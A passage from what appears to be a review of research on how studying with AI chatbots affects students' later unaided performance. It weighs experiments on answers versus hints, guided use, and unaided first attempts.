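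There is stronger evidence that guidance helps. In *Guidance Over Adoption*, Gallegos (2026) built a chatbot for an econometrics course in Chile and ran two randomised experiments with about 300 students. Before the midterm, a third of the students received emails encouraging them to use the chatbot. The emails increased use but barely changed scores (0.05 standard deviations, easily due to chance). Before the final exam, about half received emails on how to learn with the chatbot, such as by having it explain its reasoning step by step and set practice questions. These students scored 0.22 standard deviations higher on the final. Among the business students, whose exam had open and multiple-choice parts, the gain came from the open questions.

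About 95 percent of the students who did not receive this guidance used some AI tool to study. Gallegos therefore showed that guided use works better than unguided use, but not that it works better than working without AI. Developers can also build guidance into the software, as with AI tutors that give hints instead of answers.

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) randomly assigned 211 undergraduates to work with or without access to AI. The students had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. A week later, they all took a test and wrote another essay on the topic, both without AI. Those who had been allowed AI in the first session scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on the test and 0.24 higher on the second essay.

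The benefit seemed to depend on how students used the chatbot. Those who worked with it, mostly by asking for explanations, still had an advantage a week later, while those who had it write for them did not. But only 9 percent of AI users were in the second group, probably fewer than ten people, and they had chosen to use AI that way. The experiment measured only what students learned about one topic in one sitting, so a semester of AI use could still affect their general ability to write or solve problems.

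Defenders of AI-free sessions reply that students already use AI but lack the knowledge to use it well. *Students' Use of Generative AI Tools in Multiple Choice Exams* describes an experiment in a graduate statistics course in which each of two groups could use AI on one of two midterms. AI access was associated with better scores only when students were adequately prepared. A course can also combine AI-free sessions with guided AI use, since the cycle of supervised drafts described earlier leaves most of the term for guided work.

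### Where the two views disagree

Since a course can include both kinds of work, teachers mainly have to decide how much time each deserves. The answer depends on several factual questions:

- Does practising with AI weaken unaided performance? Supporters of AI-free sessions expect students who lean on AI to do worse when it is gone. Supporters of guided use expect little or no loss among students who use it for explanations and feedback.

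- Does an unaided first attempt protect students who use AI afterwards? Even if AI does cause a loss, a few supervised drafts might not prevent it. Supporters of the sessions need evidence both that the order of work matters and that a realistic amount of unaided work is enough.

- Can teachers change how students use AI at home? Gallegos's emails raised the share of students who reported using the chatbot mostly as a tutor by about 10 percentage points. In an earlier survey, Contractor and Reyes (2025), in *Generative AI in Higher Education*, found that students intended to use AI less under stricter rules, though some may not know what the rules are. Both results rely on what students say they do or would do.

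- Can people learn to judge work that they have never learned to produce? Martins's grading scheme assumes that correcting AI drafts can build judgement. Many supporters of unaided work think that students need to have built arguments themselves before they can reliably see what is wrong with a chatbot's. Workers who check AI output face the same question.

- Does practice on short pieces carry over to long ones? If it does, supervised drafts could help students write better papers at home. If Genovese is right that it doesn't, courses that replace long papers with short drafts will lose an ability that they meant to protect.

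## Does practising with AI weaken what people can do without it?

Practising with AI sometimes leaves people less able to work without it. The clearest losses come from experiments in which people could get answers from a chatbot while a comparison group solved problems without one. In other experiments, people who had used AI later worked without it about as well as the comparison group, or slightly better.

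### Practice with a chatbot that gives answers

The best-known experiment took place at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, randomly assigned nearly 1,000 students to three ways of practising maths. One group used textbooks and class notes. Another used GPT Base, a chat program that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and worked much like ChatGPT. The rest used GPT Tutor, which, according to Knowledge at Wharton, included input from teachers and gave students hints instead of answers. The experiment involved about fifty classrooms and four 90-minute sessions, which covered roughly 15 percent of the semester's curriculum, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

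Students with GPT Base scored 48 percent higher than students with textbooks on the practice problems, but 17 percent lower on a later test without AI. The hints in GPT Tutor prevented most of this loss. Bastani and colleagues think that students used GPT Base as a "crutch" and so learned little from the practice.

Students in the experiment practised and took the test in a single session, so the result doesn't show whether the loss lasted. The chatbot also had the practice problems loaded in advance, which made copying an answer easier than usual. GPT-4 is now more than three years old, and it is hard to predict how a repeat with a stronger model would turn out. Such a model gives correct answers more often, which could make copying more tempting, but it may also explain things better.

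The problem also appeared with a newer model in three randomised experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited online, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026). In the first experiment, 354 people worked on 15 fraction problems. One group could ask GPT-5 for help in a sidebar during the first 12 problems, and typing "answer?" was enough to get the solution. The sidebar then disappeared without warning. On the last three problems, this group solved 57 percent, compared with 74 percent for people who had worked alone throughout (d = −0.45).

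That gap is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, in order to remove people who couldn't do fractions. But someone with AI could pass this check by copying:

AI group: 185 of 191 people kept, or 97 percent

comparison group: 120 of 163 people kept, or 74 percent

The AI group therefore kept the kind of weak participants that the comparison group lost. Liu and colleagues fixed this in a repeat with 667 people, using three easy problems, done before anyone had AI, to decide who stayed in. The two groups then lost similar shares (12 and 13 percent). The comparison group also had a sidebar of solutions they had already seen, which disappeared at the same moment as the AI. This time the AI group solved 71 percent of the problems and the comparison group 77 percent (d = −0.20). The gap was less than half as large as before,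 though still unlikely to be due to chance. In another experiment, 201 people answered reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college admissions test. Those who had used AI for the first five questions then solved 76 percent of the last three, compared with 89 percent for the others.

Some of these people may have been able to solve the problems but unwilling to try. After losing the AI, participants in the first fraction experiment skipped 20 percent of the problems, compared with 11 percent in the comparison group. In the repeat, the figures were 10 and 7 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Those extra skipped problems would explain only half of the six-point gap, even if people would have solved them all. The skipping is still more direct evidence about persistence than the attendance and quiz studies that supporters of AI-free sessions can cite.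 However, participants' pay did not depend on right answers, and a student in an exam has more reason to keep trying.

Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after sessions of about 15 minutes, so they don't know whether the effect would last until the next day. But they cite a randomised trial, Barcaui's *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (2025), which they say found lasting losses among undergraduates who had used AI for coursework.

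### Losses in everyday schoolwork

Experimenters usually choose the AI tool and the assignment. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) examines what happens when students make their own choices. It followed 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in one county in central China over 30 months. The share of students there using generative AI rose from almost none in 2022 to about 80 percent by June 2025. The local education bureau supplied homework scores, the time each assignment took, and monthly closed-book exam results.

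Because the students had chosen whether to use AI, Strömberg and colleagues compared how much each group's scores changed, a method called difference-in-differences. For students who first used AI in October 2024, for example, they measured the change from September's scores and subtracted the change among students who never took up AI. They did this for every starting month and averaged the results.

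With the average score of students not using AI set at 100, the calculation after about six months looks roughly like this:

effect = (users after − users before) − (never-users after − never-users before)

effect = (80 − 100) − (100 − 100) = −20

If an unusually hard exam had lowered everyone's score by five points, the subtraction would have removed that drop. It also removes any fixed difference between the groups, such as one group having richer parents. The method assumes that the two groups would have changed in the same way if nobody had taken up AI. Nobody can observe that directly, but in the ten months before students started using AI, the groups' exam scores were almost identical and moved together.

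Over the same period, homework scores rose by 18 percent, and the average time per assignment fell from 64 to about 45 minutes. Exam scores fell by about 5 percent among students who reported less than an hour of AI use a week, and by about 30 percent among those who reported five hours or more. Among students who had used AI for at least two years, scores fell by 24 percent on the high school entrance exam and 18 percent on the college entrance exam. The evidence for the entrance exams is weaker, because each student takes them only once or twice and there is no monthly record to compare.

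A student who loses interest in school might start using AI and stop studying in the same month, and the method would then attribute the resulting drop in exam scores to AI. Strömberg and colleagues answer that exam averages almost never fall that far for other reasons. Only five students who weren't using AI had a drop of more than 20 percent over six months. Such drops were rare among non-users even in 2022 and 2023, when most students who lost interest would not yet have been using AI. The result also held on county-wide exams (−23 percent), which individual teachers could not make easier for their own classes.

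The starting dates are another weakness. Students reported them in a June 2025 survey, in some cases more than two years after they had started. Teachers told them to look up when they had registered for each tool, but nobody checked whether they did.

The size of the effect is also hard to believe. A fall of 20 percent amounted to 1.4 standard deviations, enough to take an average student down to about the bottom 8 percent. The World Bank blog post *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* calls this "extraordinarily large". Part of it comes from averaging marks over seven to nine subjects. Students' averages differ less than their marks in any one subject, so the same fall covers more standard deviations. In maths alone the loss was 0.84 standard deviations, which is still very large for education research. Yet total study time fell by only 5 or 6 percent. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that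 homework is unusually valuable practice and that students who hand their weekend homework to AI probably hand over other work too. They may be right, but the direction of the result is more credible than its size until someone repeats the study elsewhere.

Evidence from an American learning platform also suggests a loss, though a much smaller one. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, analysed 3.2 million interactions on ALEKS, an online maths program, from 2015 to 2025. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require moving points and lines on a graph. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27 percent relative to graph problems. It fell by 31 percent for high school students and 9 percent for middle school students, with no clear change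 for fifth-graders.

To test whether students had simply become faster at word problems, Rismanchian and colleagues looked at a placement test that colleges give with or without a supervisor. Response times on word problems fell by about 12 percent relative to graph problems when the test was unsupervised, but didn't fall when it was supervised. This suggests that the faster students were using AI.

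The supervised test also included some questions that the software assigned at random, which showed how much students had retained. Over the same eleven quarters, the odds of a correct answer on word problems fell by 25 percent relative to graph problems. Odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. If students had previously got 60 percent right, the change would work out as follows:

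odds before = 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5

odds after = 1.5 × 0.75 = 1.125, or about 53 percent right

This estimate comes from only 6,698 answers, and the data are consistent with a fall in the odds of anywhere from 2 to 44 percent. On unsupervised tests, the same calculation gave an 85 percent rise. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI could explain opposite results in the two settings, but two separate causes could also produce them. For example, a decline in students' reading since 2022 could have lowered supervised scores on word problems while cheating raised unsupervised ones. The study also has no record of who used AI. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, although a finding that its customers are learning less is unlikely to help the company's sales.

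Students and teachers may be slow to notice such losses. In China, a teacher usually saw a student's marks in only one subject, where a 20 percent drop is not so rare. Strömberg and colleagues also point out that the Turkish students who did worse after using AI did not think they had learned less.

### Experiments that found no loss

In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?*, Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised experiment in a course on mathematical proofs at Carnegie Mellon University. They gave 75 students access to two AI tools after the first midterm, while another 78 had to wait until after the second. One tool was a GPT-4o chatbot. The other commented on a student's proof, but only after the student had submitted an attempt.

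Students with early access scored 2.56 points higher on homework. On the second midterm, which everyone took without AI, the two groups' scores did not differ significantly. With about 76 students in each group, the margin of error is roughly 0.3 standard deviations either way, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit or harm. Students in the waiting group were also free to use ChatGPT or any other outside help on their homework. The experiment shows that better homework scores need not lead to better exam scores, but it doesn't show that AI is harmless.

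Contractor and Reyes found a gain in their experiment with 35-minute study sessions, described earlier. On a test without AI straight after the session, students who had been allowed AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher. The advantage of 0.21 a week later is less certain. Its standard error was 0.116, which gives this rough 95 percent confidence interval:

0.21 ± (2 × 0.116) = −0.02 to +0.44 standard deviations

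The range just includes zero. The one-week result also weakened between versions of Contractor and Reyes's analysis, from about 76 percent of the immediate gain in July 2026 to 54 percent in October. Rule-breaking may have inflated the immediate result, because students in the AI group were more likely to admit to it on that test. Leaving out everyone who admitted it cuts the gain to 0.15. Nobody broke the rules on the test a week later, but its result is less precise. Together, the two tests make a large loss unlikely in this setting and suggest a modest gain.

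Students who had worked without AI thought access to it would have raised their later test scores by about 25 percentage points, but the actual gain was about four. Students who had been allowed AI guessed a gain of three points.

Gains are not unusual in this research. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other experiments that gave learners AI and then tested them without it, and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations. They note that many studies use specially designed tutors, so this average is weak evidence about ordinary chatbots. Another average deserves even less trust. Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026) reports that a journal retracted a meta-analysis with an average gain of 0.867 because the journal's editor no longer had confidence in the analysis. Two critics, Ingebrigtsen and Lukic, had complained of inconsistent study counts, poor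 weighting and overstated effects.

### Answers or explanations

A student stuck on an equation can ask a chatbot for the solution, or ask why the last step failed. The second request leaves the student some of the work. This difference is the best-supported explanation for the conflicting results, because several researchers have tested it by random assignment.

In the Turkish experiment, Bastani and colleagues gave both AI groups GPT-4 and the same lessons, and randomly assigned students to get either answers or hints. The students with hints avoided most of the loss in unaided performance, but they did not end up clearly ahead of the students who used textbooks without AI.

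Contractor and Reyes identified six experiments that randomly steered some learners away from copying while everyone used the same AI tool. In four of them, the steered group did better on later tests:

- by 0.18 standard deviations in the Turkish trial, with hints instead of answers;
- by 0.22 in Gallegos's course in Chile, with emails on how to study with a chatbot;
- by 0.13 to 0.14 in a study by Kreijkes and colleagues, which had secondary school students take notes as well as use AI;
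- by 0.78 in a study by Hou and colleagues, which gave learners a structured sequence of prompts.

The other two found no such benefit. Franco and colleagues gave students written guidance. Fewer students then pasted whole questions into the chatbot, but their exam scores did not rise. In a 90-minute exercise, Bassner and colleagues compared a hint-giving programming tutor with ordinary ChatGPT and with no AI. Chen and colleagues report that both AI groups wrote better programs during the exercise, but neither gained significantly more knowledge than the group without AI.

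All six experiments compared one way of using AI with another. Most of the evidence therefore shows that AI explanations are better than AI answers, but not whether they are better than practising without AI.

Hints also help only if the tutor sticks to giving hints. Chen and colleagues instructed their chatbot to ask guiding questions and avoid giving final answers. In one conversation they reproduce, a student replied "I don't know, tell me", and the chatbot supplied the next step. The student then demanded the answer and got most of it. Even a stricter tutor can't stop a student from opening ordinary ChatGPT in another window. Strömberg and colleagues note that tutoring programs are often free or cheap in China, yet most students in the county they studied used general chatbots that gave quick answers.

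Studies that observe how people choose to use AI support the same conclusion, but they are much weaker evidence. In the repeated fraction experiment, Liu and colleagues asked participants how they had used GPT-5. The 61 percent who mainly wanted answers later solved 65 percent of the problems alone. The 27 percent who asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent, almost the same as the comparison group's 77 percent. Asking for answers appears to have caused the whole loss.

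The remaining 12 percent give a reason to doubt that conclusion. These 37 people said they hadn't used the AI, so they had practised much as the comparison group did. If only the kind of practice mattered, they should also have solved about 77 percent of the problems, but they solved 89 percent. They were probably more able or more motivated to begin with, although the three easy problems at the start didn't show it. People who asked for answers may have been less able or less motivated, in which case they would have done worse with or without AI.

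The same doubt applies to the proof course. Once everyone had access, each additional 100 messages to the chatbot was associated with an exam score about three points lower. But students with less confidence in their own ability sent more messages, and struggling students have more reason to ask for help. Chen and colleagues adjusted for earlier exam scores and confidence, which reduces this problem but can't remove it. Use of the feedback tool, which required students to make an attempt first, was not associated with lower scores.

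Sorting people by how they use AI also takes some judgement. In July, Contractor and Reyes classed 32 percent of AI users as having the chatbot do the work for them. In October, they put 9 percent in that group and 27 percent in a new mixed category. The mixed users later did about as well on the test as those who only asked for explanations, so getting some text from AI may do little harm if the student also works to understand the topic.

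### Why else the results differ

How people used AI probably doesn't fully explain the results. The studies also differed in their comparison groups and in when they tested people.

| Study | What the comparison group did | When the test came | Result for AI users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Practised with textbooks and notes | Same session | 17 percent lower with answers, little loss with hints |
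| Liu and colleagues, repeat | Solved the same problems and saw the solution after mistakes | Immediately | 71 percent solved, against 77 |
| Strömberg and colleagues | Did their homework without AI | Every month | About 20 percent lower after six months |
| Chen and colleagues | Did homework without the course's AI tools | Next midterm | No significant difference |
| Contractor and Reyes | Read, searched the web and wrote for the same length of time | Immediately and a week later | 0.28, then 0.21 standard deviations higher |

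Differences in study time may well explain why the findings differ. Contractor and Reyes kept students in a room with little else to do, and both groups worked for about 33 minutes, whereas Chinese students who took up AI cut their homework time by almost a third. Contractor and Reyes warn that their result does not mean AI will raise learning overall, because students outside a laboratory can use it to finish early.

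The Chinese data fit this explanation. About 81 percent of students who had used AI for more than five months finished their homework faster than the quickest non-users, and the exam losses were concentrated among these faster students. AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users did about as well on exams. Their earlier scores were about average, so they don't seem to have been unusually good students. But they may have had stricter parents or a better idea of how to learn with AI, and Strömberg and colleagues say that making the faster AI users spend longer might not help. None of the experiments in the table randomly varied whether students could use AI to finish early, so the role of time remains a plausible conjecture.

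How long people used AI can't explain why some studies find losses and others gains. Liu and colleagues found a loss after about 15 minutes, and Contractor and Reyes found a gain after 35. Longer use may still make a loss bigger. In China, the fall in monthly exam scores grew for about six months before levelling off. Gaps in knowledge could have been building up, or students could have been getting better at handing their homework to AI. Some students may also have reported the date they opened an account, even though they didn't start using AI seriously until later. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference between shorter and longer studies, but such comparisons are weak because the studies differ in many other ways.

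The type of task might also matter. Contractor and Reyes had students learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing. A good explanation can teach facts and concepts quickly, but people mostly learn to add fractions or write proofs through repeated practice. This would explain why AI helped in that study and not in the others, but the Chinese results don't fit it well. Losses there were largest in subjects such as politics and geography, at about 27 percent, compared with 22 percent in maths, 17 percent in English and 9 percent in Chinese. Students who paste in a geography question and copy the answer may never read an explanation, so these differences could reflect how students used AI in each subject. None of these studies separated the effect of the task from the effect of how students used AI.

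Improvements in AI models seem to have made less difference than one might expect. Liu and colleagues found losses with GPT-5, while Contractor and Reyes found gains with the older GPT-4o. In China, the loss after five months of use shrank from about 25 percent in early 2023 to 16 percent in June 2025. Better models may have contributed, though Strömberg and colleagues think students or teachers were adapting. No study in the table tested a model released in 2026.

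The results may depend a good deal on what the comparison group did. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, people without AI practised exactly the skill that the test measured and saw the correct solution whenever they made a mistake. AI users who copied answers missed this close-to-ideal practice. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students without AI spent just over half their time on writing and note-taking, while the test covered facts and concepts. AI shifted only about 5 percent of students' time, or less than two minutes, from writing and note-taking to reading and searching, so the chatbot's explanations probably mattered more.

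In an AI-free session, a student who works alone and soon gets feedback is in much the same position as Liu and colleagues' comparison group. But a student who gets stuck and receives no feedback might well have learned more from a chatbot that explained the difficult step.

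## Does an unaided first attempt protect later unaided work?

Teachers who run AI-free sessions rely on having students start alone and use AI later. Researchers have tested this order in several short experiments. In most, people who started unaided did better on later work without AI than people who had used it freely from the start. One fairly large experiment suggested the opposite, and nobody appears to have tested the practice over a full term.

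A first attempt without AI can protect students only if free use of AI leaves them worse off than working without it, and starting alone prevents at least part of that loss. To test this, an experiment needs one group that starts alone and then uses AI, another that has AI throughout, and a third that never has it. All three groups then need to take a test without AI.

### Having ideas before asking ChatGPT

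In *Think first, ChatGPT later*, Wong and Qiu (2026) asked 196 university students in three groups to improve a product creatively. One group worked alone, one used ChatGPT however they liked, and one had to come up with their own ideas before working with ChatGPT to improve, develop and evaluate them. Afterwards, everyone had to invent a product without ChatGPT.

The students who could use AI freely produced the most creative solutions to the first task, but on the second they did only about as well as the students who had worked alone from the start. The students who had to think first gained no advantage on the first task but outperformed both other groups on the second.

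This result is the most encouraging one for AI-free assignments, but it does not show that an unaided first attempt protects later unaided work. Students who worked alone did no better on the second task than students who used ChatGPT freely, so free use had caused no loss to prevent. Both the students who worked alone and the best group had come up with their own ideas, but only the best group then worked on those ideas with ChatGPT. An AI-free session with nothing after it would resemble working alone.

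The best group also received instructions on how to use ChatGPT, which the free users did not. Wong and Qiu found that free users most often told ChatGPT to generate solutions, while the best group more often had it improve their own ideas. That difference helped explain the best group's later advantage in originality. The experiment could not separate the effect of the order from that of the instructions, because no group received the same advice but could open ChatGPT immediately. If a teacher collects an unaided draft and then lets students use AI as they please, the students might not get the same benefit.

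*Math Education with Large Language Models* (Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) better isolated the effect of order. In its first experiment, 1,200 participants practised high-school maths problems. Some had to attempt each problem before seeing the correct answer, and others saw the answer first. Some saw only the answer, while others also got an explanation written by an AI model. Everyone then solved new but similar problems without help.

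People who had seen explanations did better on this test than people who had seen only answers, and the benefit was largest for those who had tried the problems first. Explanations also seemed to help people who read them before trying. The researchers varied the order but kept the explanations the same, so the result is good evidence that trying a problem first makes a later explanation more useful. It also fits the research on productive failure.

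The experiment is less informative about what students do at home. Participants received a fixed explanation for each problem and could not hand the next one to a chatbot, whereas a student with ChatGPT can skip the attempt when nobody requires it. Kumar and colleagues also showed everyone the correct answers, so they did not compare AI explanations with a teacher's comments.

### Making students wait for AI

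In *Access Timing as Scaffolding*, Rotter, Benazet i Montobbio and Hernández-Leo (2026) found a loss from free AI use and a way to avoid it. In their study, 105 university students read three short texts about social media and self-image and answered three multiple-choice questions on each. They had to get each question right before moving on. One group had a chatbot throughout, another never had one, and a third could use one only after a program unlocked it.

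Rotter and colleagues had trained this program on simulated students. It used how often a student had failed the current question, how long the student had spent, and whether the student had used AI on earlier texts. The training rewarded it for giving access after the student had struggled and penalised it for giving access too soon.

After a group drawing exercise, meant to clear the texts from short-term memory, everyone answered new questions about them without AI. The average scores out of 8 were:

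- 4.03 for students with constant access;
- 5.11 for students with timed access;
- 5.25 for students with no access.

Students with timed access to AI outscored those with constant access by 0.59 standard deviations. They did not outscore students without AI, and the small gap between those two groups could easily be due to chance. Students with timed access were also better than constant users at telling which of their answers were right, and about as good at it as students without AI. This matters because many teachers worry about students having a false sense of mastery.

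However, the students with timed access hardly used the chatbot. They sent an average of 2.5 requests, compared with 11.3 among students with constant access, and 16 of the 37 sent none, either because they never got access or because they chose not to use it. Their good scores may therefore reflect how little they used AI rather than when they used it. To separate the two, researchers would have to give another group the same small number of requests at the beginning of each text.

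The result is also less certain than it looks, because Rotter and colleagues put everyone in a session in the same condition but analysed the scores as if they had assigned each student separately. They ran nine sessions, or roughly three per condition. If one session attracted keener students, or fell at a time of day when people were tired, the whole condition's average would move. Accounting for even a modest similarity among students in the same session could make the gap between conditions statistically insignificant.

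A required attempt helps only if the student takes it seriously. One participant in the timed group admitted being tempted to answer wrongly on purpose to unlock the chatbot. A student in an AI-free class could similarly hand in a few careless paragraphs, then write the real essay at home with AI.

Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, found a tendency toward lower test scores when students had to wait for an AI tutor, though they had expected waiting to help. They gave 334 students in Berlin 25 minutes to study seven pages of an economics textbook. One group had only the text, another also had an AI tutor throughout, and a third had to read alone for ten minutes before the tutor appeared. All then took a 25-question test without the text or the tutor, earning 25 cents per correct answer.

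Students with immediate access to AI scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than students with only the text. Those who had to wait scored 0.13 higher, which could be due to chance. The immediate-access group scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than the group that waited, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.066). The data are consistent with anything from almost no difference to an advantage of about 0.4 for immediate access.

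Fischer and colleagues assigned each student separately and included every condition in each session, so their design is stronger than Rotter and colleagues'. But their students only read for ten minutes, and could not take notes or highlight the text. They made no first attempt, whereas a student writing a draft has to produce an argument. The students who waited also had the tutor for only 15 minutes, so they got less help and got it later. Once they had access, they sent a burst of long requests, while students with immediate access started slowly and asked more as they went along.

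Differences between the tasks may explain much of the disagreement. Students in Rotter and colleagues' experiment could paste a question into the chatbot and get the answer, and the researchers had strongly encouraged them to use it. In Berlin, students had no questions to answer while they studied and could not finish early, so the AI tutor could do little except explain the text. Making students wait to use AI may be useful when it would otherwise do the work for them, but may only delay the explanation when explaining is all it can do.

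All of these students took their final test in the same sitting. After a month, the effect of an unaided start could disappear, or it could be larger, because people remember material better when they have produced it themselves.

### When time is short

The benefit of starting unaided also depends on having enough time. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 American adults to imagine that they sat on a city council and to write an essay on whether to accept a deal from a company that had contaminated the water supply. Participants had seven documents of varying relevance and reliability, including a leaked cost estimate and a campaign pamphlet.

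Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes. Some could use a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, during the first third of that time, some during the last third, some throughout and some not at all. Essays earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each judgement of a source's reliability, and lost points for errors, repetition and invented facts. The average scores were:

| When the chatbot was available | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
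|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

When people had 10 minutes, those who got the chatbot only at the end did significantly worse than those who had it at the beginning or throughout. With 30 minutes, the order reversed, and people who started unaided scored about a point higher. The reversal as a whole is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the advantage at 30 minutes is only a trend, because no two of the four 30-minute groups differed significantly in their essay scores.

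Two of the 30-minute groups had the same amount of unaided time but in a different order. One had the chatbot for ten minutes and then worked alone for twenty, while the other worked alone for twenty and then had the chatbot for ten. The group that started alone scored 1.26 points higher. The difference is not statistically significant, but it is what one would expect if an AI's first answer narrows what people go on to consider.

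The arguments in the essays fit this explanation. Zhi and colleagues counted the valid arguments that the chatbot had not given. People who started alone and got the chatbot at the end produced 1.8 more such arguments when given 30 minutes instead of 10, and people who never had it produced 2.1 more. For people who had it at the start or throughout, the extra time added almost none.

Using AI after working alone also had a benefit. Among people given 30 minutes, those who got the chatbot at the end wrote less one-sided essays than those who never had it, and made about as many arguments. Eight of them had argued only against the company's offer before they got the chatbot, and they then added about two arguments for the offer that the chatbot had also raised. This supports having students use AI to revise a supervised draft, at least for essays that need to weigh both sides.

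The essay scores measure how well people did the task, partly with AI, and do not show whether they could write a better essay alone next time. Zhi and colleagues came closer to testing this by asking participants to summarise the documents from memory after the 30-minute task. People who never used the chatbot recalled about 3.0 of the seven documents, compared with 2.6 for those who had it only at the end, 2.2 for those who had it only at the start and 2.0 for those who had it throughout. Only the difference between the groups that never had it and had it throughout was statistically significant. Starting alone may therefore have prevented some of the loss, but the test measured memory of the documents rather than the ability to reason about new ones.

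In a pilot without a time limit, people took about 20 minutes on average, so the 10-minute groups probably had about half the time they wanted. In those groups, 38 percent of the people who got the chatbot at the end said they could not use it effectively. A 50-minute class session may be long enough for most students, but slower writers may need to continue in another session, which would probably serve them better than opening the chatbot early.

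### Studies that lasted for months

Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, recorded the brain activity of people writing essays in several sessions over four months. In the first three sessions, some used ChatGPT, some used a search engine, and some used neither. In the fourth, 18 people switched, either from ChatGPT to writing unaided or the reverse. Those who had started unaided remembered more of their essays and showed more widespread connections in their brain activity than those who had started with ChatGPT.

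The fourth session doesn't clearly show that starting unaided helps, because it compared people who were using ChatGPT with people who were not. The differences could come from what they had done in earlier months or from the tool they used that day. A test of protection would require people to write alone, then use ChatGPT, and then write alone again, and no one did this. With only 18 people, a few unusual participants could also have produced much of the result.

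A small study in Japan comes closest to the classroom practice. *A Cynical Pilot Study on AI-Assisted University Student Writing Development* (Thomas and Huntley, 2026) followed 93 first-year students who were learning English. The students wrote in class for 15 minutes, supervised and without AI, five times during a semester. One group then revised each draft alone with a checklist, while the other used the same checklist to ask ChatGPT for feedback. The researchers scored only the unaided first drafts, so ChatGPT's corrections could not inflate the results.

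Between the first and fourth drafts, the average score on a four-point scale rose by 0.21 among students who revised alone and by 0.18 among those who used ChatGPT. Thomas and Huntley left out the fifth draft because they thought its topic was harder. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and its reported size and test statistic give this rough 95 percent confidence interval:

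standard error = 0.039 ÷ 0.713 = 0.055

0.039 ± (2 × 0.055) = −0.07 to +0.15 points

The ChatGPT users may therefore have improved slightly more than the others, or up to 0.15 points less. A difference of 0.15 points would be most of the gain.

Both groups regularly wrote unaided drafts, so comparing them doesn't show whether the drafts kept the ChatGPT users' skills intact or whether occasional editing with ChatGPT was harmless anyway. Telling these explanations apart would require a group that used ChatGPT and never wrote alone in class.

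The improvement itself is also doubtful. The score combined length, variety of vocabulary, accuracy and the share of sentences relevant to the topic, and nearly all of the rise came from relevance. Thomas and Huntley counted phrases such as "Hello" as irrelevant. The first topic was a self-introduction, where students would include greetings, and the fourth was plans for the summer. The score may have risen because the later topics invited fewer greetings, whether or not the students became better writers.

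Thomas and Huntley also assigned the groups by class cohort. The ChatGPT users had spent 45 minutes reading English just before they wrote, which could have improved their accuracy. Students revised at home, where those who were supposed to work alone could have used AI. The ChatGPT users handed in more plagiarised work, including some of the drafts they were meant to write in class. The researchers removed those drafts from the data, which would have made the ChatGPT users look better if weaker students were more likely to copy.

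*Beyond Access* (2026) compared students with no AI, free AI use and guided AI use in an undergraduate statistics course. The guided students had the highest average on all three unaided quizzes that everyone took during the experiment. On the quiz with the clearest difference, they scored 23 points higher than students without AI, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 39 points. They also scored about 14 points higher than both other groups on the final exam, but that lead could be due to chance.

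These results agree with Wong and Qiu's finding that guided AI use can beat working alone, but they are exploratory, and the largest quiz gap probably exaggerates the benefit. The course tested guidance as a whole, so it cannot show how much an unaided first attempt would contribute by itself.

### Courses that check students after they use AI

Some computing teachers let students use AI on homework but then require them to show, without it, that they understand what they handed in. If this works, a course might not need an unaided first attempt.

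*Ensuring Computer Science Learning in the AI Era* (Chung, 2026) describes such a course for 14 students, nearly all of them postgraduates, at Lawrence Technological University in Michigan. Each programming assignment counted for about 2 percent of the grade, and the closed-book quiz that followed counted for more. Students had to explain particular lines, fill in missing code or describe their algorithm. Chung found almost no correlation between the share of code that students said AI had written and their total score (r = 0.105).

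The correlation comes from only 14 people, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.45 to +0.60, so heavy AI users could have done considerably worse or considerably better. Students also estimated their own AI use, and stronger students may have used AI differently. Most importantly, the course had no group that used AI without taking the quizzes, although Chung concludes that the quizzes reduced the risks of AI use.

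In *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews*, Fowles, Falor and colleagues (2026) studied a larger introductory programming course at Utah State University. In autumn 2025, its 96 students could use AI freely on weekly assignments. After each one, they had a 15-minute interview with a teaching assistant, who asked what their code did and why they had written it that way. The interview counted for 70 percent of the assignment grade, and students who missed it got zero for the whole assignment.

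The same instructor had given identical supervised exams in 2023 and 2024, when the course banned AI. Average scores in 2025 were about 2 percent higher on the first exam than in either earlier year. On the second exam, they were about the same as in 2023 and slightly higher than in 2024. None of these differences was statistically significant. Scores held steady even though students seemed to be using more AI, since pasted text rose from 61 to 68 percent of all the characters they entered.

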